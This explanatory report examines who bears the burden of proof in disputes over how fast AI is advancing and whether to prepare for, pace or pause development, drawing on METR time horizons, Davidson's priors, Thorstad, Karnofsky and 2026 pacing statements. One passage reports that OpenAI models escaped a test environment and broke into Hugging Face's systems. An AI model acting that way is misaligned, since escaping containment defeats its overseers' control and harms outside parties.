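# Who must prove what about the pace of AI progress: the burden of proof and expert disagreement in decisions to prepare or pause

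## What a burden of proof is, and what is disputed about AI progress

The burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for a claim, and whoever bears it loses the point if the reasons fall short. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it applies both to claims about how fast AI is improving and to claims about whether governments and companies should prepare for more powerful systems, slow their development, or pause it. People who disagree about AI often disagree about who bears each burden, but they seldom say so openly.

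adgeo, a pseudonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, describes a typical exchange. To argue that AI with general human abilities may arrive soon, adgeo shows people a curve from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It plots the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and it climbs exponentially. Acquaintances who know their statistics reply that past performance is no guarantee of future returns: METR has measured the curve up to the present, and anything beyond that is extrapolation. Nobody in this exchange disputes the data. Each side thinks that the other owes the next argument.

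Commentators disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts it on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level. A commenter on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a post debated on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, puts it on anyone who extends a trend without explaining its cause, a practice the commenter calls "mysticism".

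### Burden, standard and presumption

The terms "burden of proof" and "presumption" come from the courts. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof. The accused is presumed innocent and can win without calling any witnesses. More generally, a presumption is whatever people treat as true until someone meets the burden of showing otherwise.

The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how strong the reasons must be. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts mostly decline to put a number on that, though legal scholars often suggest a probability of 90% or more. In a civil suit, the claimant usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. Evidence that makes a claim 70% likely would therefore be enough in a civil suit but not in a prosecution. This is how a criminal jury could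 acquit O. J. Simpson of two killings and a civil jury could later find him liable for the same deaths.

In ordinary argument, no judge assigns the burden of proof. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, whose books include *Burden of Proof, Presumption and Argumentation* (2014), worked out how the legal ideas apply there. He distinguished the burden of persuasion, which depends on what each party set out to show and stays fixed throughout the discussion, from the tactical burden. The tactical burden shifts whenever one party makes a good argument, because the other must then answer it or accept a weaker position.

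By producing the curve, adgeo shifts the tactical burden to the acquaintances. Whether their reply of "no guarantee" discharges it depends on what adgeo undertook to prove. The reply defeats a claim that the trend is certain to continue, but not a claim that it is likely to continue, or likely enough to worry about, because neither of those depends on a guarantee. In many quarrels over AI forecasts, the parties likewise never settle the standard of proof, so one of them demands proof of a claim that the other never made.

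### When it matters who bears the burden

A burden of proof matters only when the evidence leaves a question open and a decision cannot wait. If the evidence settles the question, the answer is the same no matter who had to prove it. If no decision is due, people can leave the question open, as historians do when they can't tell who wrote a manuscript. A court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is not enough to settle the case, so it needs a rule for deciding who wins then.

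Decisions about AI are more like the court's than the historian's, because companies keep training more capable systems while the debate continues. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a technology that reshapes whole areas of policy. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. The current debate over AI policy has its own version, called the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

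A forecaster who puts the chance of very fast AI progress at 40% has answered the question about pace and doesn't have to say whether it will happen. A government considering a halt to training can choose a milder measure, but however uncertain it is, at some point it either acts or doesn't.

### Justifying a belief and justifying an action

The debate involves two burdens of proof, which people often confuse. The first applies to beliefs about the pace of progress, such as when transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) will arrive. Data, models of what drives the data, and past cases can all give reasons to think such a belief is true. The second burden applies to actions. The case for an action depends partly on the belief, but also on the action's downsides, whether it would work, and how bad it would be to have guessed wrong.

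adgeo's own answer to the sceptics shows how easily the two merge. The same curve, adgeo argues, places the burden differently depending on the claim. Someone who wants to put a large sum into AI stocks must show that the trend will continue, because the disaster to avoid is a plateau. Where the claim is that a dangerous AI is coming, the disaster is that the trend does continue, so the challenger must show that it will stop. As an account of decisions this has a good deal to recommend it. As an account of beliefs it fails, since a trend does not become likelier to continue because its continuing would be terrible. What the argument supports is narrower: anyone who proposes to do nothing about the danger owes reasons for thinking that safe.

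A firm belief about the pace of AI progress does not determine what to do about it either. Amodei's view of the pace stayed roughly constant while his view of what to do changed. In June 2026, he said that Anthropic had for years strongly suspected that AI would soon become one of the rare technologies that remake policy altogether. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so extra time would have had no good use. He now thought extra time would be useful, and he called for a slowdown.

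| | Favours slowing or pausing AI now | Opposes slowing or pausing AI now |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects rapid progress** | Amodei in September 2026 | Amodei's position on 2023: fast progress ahead, but no good use for the extra time |
| **Does not expect rapid progress** | Someone who thinks that existing systems already do too much harm to jobs or public debate | Someone who regards AI as one more commercial technology |

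Each of the four positions is internally consistent. Evidence about the pace of AI progress may move a person from one row to the other without changing their column.

### What "rate of progress" can mean

A claim that AI is improving quickly also needs a unit, and people use at least five.

The most familiar measure of AI progress is the benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share that a system gets right. Scores can't exceed 100%, so as systems improve, a benchmark that once separated strong systems from weak ones eventually stops doing so.

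The research group Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around that limit. The index combines many benchmarks into one score by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This puts models from different years on a common scale, even though they often have no benchmark in common.

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR gives a model tasks with known human completion times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% time horizon in minutes and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon would be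 expected to fail about half of two-hour tasks.

Pretraining loss applies to an earlier stage, when a model is learning to predict text and developers have not yet shaped it into an assistant. It measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers take the probability the model gave to each word, or fragment of a word, that came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss, also called log-perplexity, is better.

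Economic effect covers what AI changes outside the laboratory, including output per worker, employment, economic growth and AI companies' revenue. It comes closest to what most people care about, but it also depends on many things besides the technology, such as prices and how quickly firms reorganise their work.

These measures can diverge even when everyone has measured correctly. Suppose that a model's underlying ability rises by one unit a year, and that its chance of answering a question correctly follows the S-shaped curve that test designers commonly use. On a benchmark of suitable difficulty, its yearly scores might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain rises from 15 points to 23, then falls to 7. An early observer would report an acceleration and a later one a slowdown, although ability grew at the same rate throughout. With time horizons, the impression can depend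 on the chart. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart and as a steepening curve on an ordinary one, so the choice of chart can determine whether a reader calls the progress steady.

Pretraining loss has no fixed relationship to skill. A small drop may bring a large new ability or none that users notice, and later training can improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Revenue is even more disputed as evidence of ability. In the comments on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, one person held that rising AI revenue is as consistent with an investment bubble, or with useful but narrow products, as with the approach of general AI. Another replied that language models become more like general AI as they become more useful, and that revenue tracks usefulness. They agree about the revenue but disagree about the premise that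 links it to ability, and anyone who offers revenue as evidence of capability takes on the burden of defending that premise.

### Preparing, pacing and pausing

This report also distinguishes between preparing, pacing and pausing. Preparing means taking measures that make fast progress less harmful without stopping it, such as monitoring, security, emergency plans and legal powers that a government holds in reserve. Pacing is the usual word in the 2026 debate for deliberately slowing gains in capability without stopping them. Pausing means stopping the development of more capable AI for a time or until some condition is met.

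In practice, preparing, pacing and pausing can be hard to tell apart. Amodei's June essay defends transparency laws and the collection of data on AI's effects on work as steps that keep options open, which is purely preparation. His September essay defines pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models (to align a model is to make its behaviour match what its developers intend) and that outside evaluators confirm it. He adds that this does not mean halting training. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) instead defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a long enough delay would be hard to tell from a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part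 2* (2026), though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The meaning of "pause" has been no clearer. In *Pause For Thought*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what the word meant. He sorted their proposals into a simple pause of fixed length, a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a regulatory pause that lasts until an oversight agency is ready, and a total stop. Some participants wanted no pause.

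Who bears the burden of proof depends on how a pause ends. After a fixed six-month pause, development resumes whether or not anyone has shown it to be safe. If a pause instead lasts until a condition is met, developers bear the burden throughout. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) combines the two awkwardly, calling for a six-month pause but also demanding proof.

### Calls to pause or pace, 2023 to 2026

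That open letter appeared on 22 March 2023 and has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The request was narrower than much of the coverage suggested. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explain that it covered neither AI research in general nor the use of systems already on the market. But the standard of proof was as high as any court's. Developers and outside experts were to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter cites as legal precedent an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development principle that AI should not pose unreasonable safety risk, which is a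 much lower standard. A car meets that lower standard, even though nobody could prove beyond reasonable doubt that it will never hurt anyone.

Three years later, the requests came from inside AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reported this as a call for the slowdown itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, was signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, and the count soon passed 1,200. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the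 US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

Despite its title, the statement was a request to prepare. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that it did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Nolan also quoted a policy specialist who had talked to many signatories and said they did not want a pause. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, read the statement the same way. Individual signatories went further, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who added a personal comment that survival required coordination to slow the race.

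Calls for an actual slowdown came in September. In a letter dated 4 September on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. The word "demonstrably" leaves the burden of proof with the laboratories. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and within two days heads of other large AI companies had joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

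Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He calls this process recursive self-improvement in his essay, and it is also known as AI R&D acceleration. The second was that OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the acceleration, the break-in is evidence about danger rather than pace, so it would count in favour of caution even if progress were slow.

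On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an executive order of the same day that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control the companies committed to: internal monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

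The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. The companies took on the burden of showing an auditor that their controls work, but the presumption is still that development continues.

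## The view that forecasters of rapid change must make the case

Anyone who expects AI to transform society within a few years is predicting something that has rarely happened. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. AI researchers have also been badly wrong before. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Many sceptics conclude that forecasters of rapid change bear the burden of proof, and that until they meet it, everyone else may presume that AI will change the world at about the speed of earlier technologies.

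In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century's worth of new technology in a few years.

Sceptics often answer such claims by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Probability theory makes this precise. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give the claim before considering the specific evidence, and expresses it as odds. They then multiply those odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, so evidence that is nine times more likely if the claim is true raises its probability to 50%. With a prior of 0.1%, the evidence has to be 999 times more likely to do the same. The burden of proof therefore depends on how low the prior is, and most of the dispute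 is about what the prior should be.

### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses the slogan, counting a claim as extraordinary if its prior probability is low. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

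That is a lot of growth. Even an AI whose intelligence doubled every two years would take twenty years to become a thousand times more intelligent, and defenders of the hypothesis usually expect faster growth. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad points out that curves of this shape have misled people before. A famous 1960 model of world population, which assumed that growth would keep accelerating, reached infinity in 2026.

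He adds four reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single slow component can also hold back a whole system. Even if engineers made nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Chips run into limits of heat, cost and the size of atoms. Finally, performance lags far behind computing power. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

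Thorstad then asks whether the hypothesis's defenders have met their burden. Bostrom defines the growth rate of intelligence as the effort put into improving a system divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard the next improvement is. To get an explosion, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If chips kept doubling under constant effort, each further gain must have become easier. But Thorstad cites economists who estimate that sustaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so hardware gains were becoming harder. The philosopher David Chalmers rests his defence on the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability exceeded the average person's and led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one case from the dawn of computing, when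 easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that growth will last.

This is a strong case against a narrow claim. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. An AI that did most scientific research as well as people do, and then stopped improving, would not meet his definition of a singularity but could still transform the economy. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complained that defenders now retreat to a "weak" singularity, in which AI improves without accelerating and reaches roughly human level. He called this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. That is fair, but it also means his low prior for the strong claim does not carry over to the weak one.

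He invited opponents to name a measure of AI ability that rises exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon, published later, partly meets this challenge because it rises exponentially. But it measures the length of tasks rather than intelligence, and exponential growth is still slower than the growth in Bostrom's model.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, base their presumption on how earlier inventions spread. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. A reader can accept the prediction without the prescription, or the reverse, because the first is about what to believe and the second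 is about what to do.

They expect gradual change because a technology must pass through several stages before it affects many people. Narayanan's World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish invention (such as large language models), innovation (products such as AI code editors) and diffusion (people adopting the products and adapting their work to them). Adoption can be slow even after a product is available. According to a 2025 article from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users had been using the company's reasoning models on a given day.

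If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a forecaster of rapid change has to prove both that AI's abilities will grow quickly and that people will quickly put them to use. A steep rise in capabilities supports only the first claim. Their argument is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise.

Narayanan has described this possibility in different ways. O'Reilly quotes him as expecting that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would follow the usual slow pattern. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity", though he also explained why he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. If the presumption holds only until there is a discontinuity, nobody can use it as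 evidence that a discontinuity won't happen, though people who predict one still have to give their reasons.

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as normal technology surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they questioned the reasoning of some new supporters, asking how good people's evidence could have been if one product changed their view of AI's whole trajectory. The same question applies to anyone who comes to expect rapid change because of one impressive release.

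*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) asks how seriously governments should take estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. The paper argues that neither method works for a unique event in a system of people and machines, so the estimates are personal judgements that look like measurements. It adds that governments have to prioritise, and that they spend little time on risks such as alien invasion. It favours policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

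Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe, but concludes that experts' guesses may still be the best evidence available and that policymakers should add tools for handling uncertainty without probabilities. The AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority in *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*.

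Low estimates of the risk are unreliable too. If nobody can defend a figure of 10%, the same is true of 0.01%, and a government that ignores the risk is in effect relying on a low figure. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good argument against basing a law on one person's number, but it doesn't support the belief that the true number is small.

*Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a still higher standard of proof. It dismisses recent forecasts of short timelines as narratives, ad hoc models and mistaken arguments, and asks for the kind of evidence used in evidence-based policy. That standard suits a programme to distribute mosquito nets, which researchers can test in a trial, but nobody can run a trial on a future technology. The standard would therefore also rule out every forecast of slow progress.

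### Karnofsky's answer to "that's too wild"

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) is the most systematic reply to this position. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and he noted that it had produced several of the reports he relied on. He put the chance of transformative AI arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He wrote that he had at first found forecasts like these too wild to accept without very good arguments.

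To explain that reaction, he suggested that people who find a claim too wild usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, someone who says that their start-up will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the huge number of start-ups that never came close. The prior probability from the simple view determines how heavy the burden of proof is. He found four such views of transformative AI.

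The most sweeping argument for this view starts from the number of centuries in human history. Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important of all. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the prior probability that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, it falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answered that people alive now would be among the very earliest humans if civilisation lasted that long, which makes their time much more likely to matter. He also noted that the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. He raised the prior to about 1 in 1,000 and conceded that this was still roughly a hundredfold below his estimate. That gap hardly matters for the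 pace of AI, because AI could bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution without making this century more important than every later one.

Economic growth gives a more relevant prior. AI that could automate research might push growth to 100% a year or more, compared with a few per cent over the past two centuries, and in 2021 growth in rich countries was stagnating. Karnofsky saw this as a good reason to doubt forecasts of such AI by 2036. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. An Open Philanthropy report that extended this pattern projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though Karnofsky did not treat that date as a forecast. Another of the foundation's reports concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible. Critics replied that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate roughly halved, whereas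 growth had sped up with earlier doublings. Karnofsky responded that economic trends alone might have led him to a 5–10% chance of a growth explosion this century, and that the rest of his estimate came from evidence about AI.

The prior that people cite most often is the history of AI hype. They argue that enthusiasts have always said human-level AI is imminent, so today's enthusiasts are probably wrong too. Karnofsky relied on an Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts, which found only one period of such hype, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts described human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the earlier failures had made them cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. On this account, the field overpromised human-level AI once, which is a reason for caution but weak evidence of a pattern.

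Karnofsky also objected to the habit of dismissing any claim that sounds grandiose or lacks an expert consensus. Some people, at some time, presumably do live through the most important century, and this habit would lead them to deny it. In *AI Timelines*, he went further and accepted some risk of self-delusion "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most". Like adgeo's argument about the METR curve, this supports acting on a modest probability but doesn't justify raising it.

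### Sixty-five years of failure

Karnofsky bases his remaining prior on the record of failed attempts to build human-level AI. Researchers have been trying since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and they had not succeeded by 2021. The question is how much this record should lower expectations.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), another report for Open Philanthropy, turned the question into a calculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI and that no one had yet built AGI.

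In the simplest version, each year of research has the same unknown chance of success. Before the work begins, the forecaster puts the chance of success in the first year at 1/(1 + *b*), as if one success and *b* failures had already occurred. Each real year of failure adds one to the failures. After *N* years, the chance that the next year also fails is (*b* + *N*)/(*b* + *N* + 1). When the forecaster multiplies together the chances for *m* years in a row, most of the terms cancel, and the chance of no success in the next *m* years is

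(*b* + *N*) / (*b* + *N* + *m*).

The number *b* is the time, in years, within which the forecaster initially gave AGI an even chance of arriving.

Take 65 years of failure and the 15 years to 2036. With *b* = 1, the chance of no success is 66/81, which leaves about an 18.5% chance of AGI. With *b* = 299, it is 364/379, which leaves about 4%. (Davidson counted 64 years of failure and 16 years ahead, and got 20% and 4.2%.)

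| First-year chance | *b* | Chance of AGI in the first 15 years | Chance in the next 15 years, after 65 years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 94% | 18.5% |
| 1/50 | 49 | 23% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 13% | 8.4% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Decades of failure should sharply lower the estimate of a forecaster who expected success at once, but barely change that of one who expected to wait centuries. However small *b* is, the chance for the next 15 years cannot exceed 15/80, or just under 19%, so the record of failure rules out great confidence that AGI is near. But the record can't by itself justify a figure of 1%. That figure also requires an initial belief, from before anyone had tried, that AGI would take many centuries.

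Davidson chose *b* by looking at comparable projects. Eleven major achievements in science and technology took a median of 75 years. After he adjusted for having picked only successes, this suggested a first-year chance of about 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, though he considered them a poor comparison. He settled on 1/300 and warned that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Changing *b* by a factor of three each way gives answers from about 1.5% to more than 8%.

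His best guess of 8% by 2036 came from a mixture of models. In some, he counted researchers' working years or growth in computing power instead of calendar years. Because both were rising fast, the years to 2036 would contain a large share of all the effort ever made. He also gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. His low estimate was 1% and his high estimate was 18%.

Karnofsky concluded that the burden on forecasters was not enormous, because Davidson's probabilities for AGI were not much lower than his own. That is right for 2036, since moving from Davidson's 8% to Karnofsky's 10% takes very little evidence. For 2060, Davidson had about 13% and Karnofsky about 50%, so Karnofsky needed evidence nearly seven times as likely if AGI was coming by then as if it was not. For 2100, moving from Davidson's 20% to Karnofsky's two-thirds required evidence eight times as likely. Those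 burdens are real, but far smaller than the word "extraordinary" suggests.

### Which past cases count

Each of these priors depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to set it, and the same forecast belongs to many such classes. The prediction that AI will soon transform the world is one of many predictions that society is about to end or be reborn, nearly all of them false. It is also a prediction that a well-funded scientific field will reach its central goal, and such fields have often done so.

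An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how a choice of this kind can hide a strong claim. The post *The basic argument for AI safety* argues that nobody can be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away. A commenter replied that the prior for any single decade is "way less than 1%" and that current AI offers little or no evidence to overcome it. In Davidson's simplest model, a 1% chance for the next decade after 70 years of failure requires a *b* of about 920. The commenter's probability is lower, so it implies that in 1956 a reasonable person would have given AGI less than an even chance of arriving before the late twenty-ninth century. That may be true, but it is a strong claim about how hard AGI is to build, and it needs support as much as the forecast does.

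Hard data doesn't always help in estimating AI risk. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers estimating the danger of AI from the number of deaths it has caused so far. This would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but the estimate would apply to today's systems, and the worry is about future ones.

In a discussion of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide to Davidson's report, one commenter called his method useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate. Davidson had accepted part of this objection. He wrote that a constant yearly chance was unrealistic, but argued that his results depended much more on the inputs than on that assumption. If the commenter is right, neither forecasters who call the burden of proof light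 nor sceptics who call it heavy have a defensible prior to support their claim.

### What later evidence does to a prior set in 2021

A prior matters less as specific evidence accumulates. Davidson's example was the release date of the next iPhone, which nobody should estimate from the history of technology once Apple has announced it. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI and how fast it was getting there, and acknowledged that some people regard this as the most important evidence.

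In 2021, Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. AGI as he defined it did not arrive by then. A forecaster who counted only the years that passed without AGI would therefore be more sceptical now than in 2021, even though in that time METR's time horizons climbed steeply and, by Amodei's account, AI systems began helping to build their successors.

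To raise 4.6% to an even chance, that progress would have to be about 21 times more likely if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it is not. Whether it is depends on what one would expect to see in a world where AGI is still far away. Someone who thinks AI could hardly contribute to AI research in such a world will consider the burden met, but someone who thinks AI could become an excellent programmer decades before it matches people at everything else will not. They disagree about what the recent evidence means, and the rarity of past transformations does little to resolve that.

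A person can take the uncertainty seriously without returning to the sceptic's presumption. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord, a philosopher, argues for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over a wide range of dates, while still finding an intelligence explosion credible.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The sceptics' demand for evidence works best against forecasts that look more rigorous than they are. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. A supporting model estimated when AI companies would have a superhuman coder, a system better than the best human programmers, and its results included 2027 as a serious possibility.

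titotal examined the model and found little empirical support for its most important parts. It gave a 45% weight to the possibility that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially even before AI sped up AI research. The modellers had an argument for this: an AI that can do tasks lasting a hundred years probably needs little extra skill for tasks lasting a thousand, whereas going from one day to ten days may be hard. But they had no data that established the faster curve, and they conceded that their choice of formula was fairly arbitrary. For one benchmark of AI research tasks, they had also adjusted the result of their curve-fitting by judgement. And a graph they had circulated did not closely match the model's typical output.

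Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several criticisms, apologised for the graph and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. An updated version of the model had already moved the median dates for a superhuman coder to 2029 and 2030, though it still gave a roughly 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. Lifland maintained that someone who accepted the rest of the model would get more than 10% for 2027 even if they were very confident that it should have no built-in faster-than-exponential growth. He saw no way to include every important factor and also have data for each. He called the model imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and challenged critics to build a better one.

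The strength of this defence depends on what the model was supposed to prove. A forecast that is better than its rivals may still be unreliable, since all of them may be poor. One participant in the discussion complained that the modellers had chosen the curves and many of the parameters to fit their intuitions, so the result was evidence of what some well-informed people believed, not an independent reason to agree with them. Another defended the model as a check that the scenario did not contradict known trends. Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the model. Thorstad was harsher in the October 2025 interview, saying that much of the research the scenario needed had never been done.

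titotal's criticisms do real damage to the model as a source of precise dates. They do much less to the claim that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, because a chance of 10% would be enough to make that true. A sceptic who wants to reject that claim as well has to argue that the chance was far below 10%, and the faults in someone else's model cannot establish that.

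## The view that those who expect a slowdown must make the case

Many people who follow AI closely start from the record of AI itself, whereas sceptics start from the rarity of past transformations. AI systems have improved along fairly regular curves for years, and extending such a curve is often the best forecast available. On this view, people who expect a slowdown have to say what will cause it, while those who expect AI to keep improving at its recent rate only have to point to the record. Scott Alexander applies a version of this rule when he challenges people who claim that AI will never reach some frightening level.

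Davidson's formula gives a rough estimate of how strong the presumption is. He applied it to a run of years without AGI, but it works equally well for years without a break in a trend. METR's data on task lengths start in 2019. If a forecaster initially gave the trend an even chance of lasting through its first year (*b* = 1), after seven unbroken years it would have an 80% chance of lasting another two, but only a 44% chance of lasting another ten. Anyone extrapolating that far needs some explanation of what drives the trend.

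The same rule applies to a person who predicts that progress will speed up. They are also predicting a break from the trend, so they need to explain what would cause it.

### Moore's law in 1995

Two people on LessWrong argued over this rule using Moore's law. One admitted that it would have been a confident prediction in 1995 to say the law would continue, but thought the burden of proof lay more with whoever expected the trend to break, or at least that it was unclear where it lay. The other replied that Moore's law did have an end, that people could estimate roughly when it would come because nobody can make a transistor smaller than an atom, and that it would have been silly to trust the trend for its own sake.

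Because atoms have a fixed size, the doubling of transistor numbers had to stop eventually, but not necessarily soon. Thorstad cites a 33 million-fold rise between 1972 and 2022, which amounts to 25 doublings in 50 years. Somebody who bet against the trend in 1995 because of this physical limit would have been wrong for decades, despite having named a real cause. To meet the burden of proof, a sceptic needs both a cause and an estimate of when it will take effect.

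The participant who had raised the physics then asked a harder question: what evidence has led people to expect AGI sooner? Suppose a person once gave an 80% chance that AGI was more than 15 years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it will arrive within ten. Both figures concern the same date, so the person's probability that AGI will arrive by then has risen from 20% to 50%. That change requires evidence about four times as likely if AGI arrives by that date as if it arrives later.

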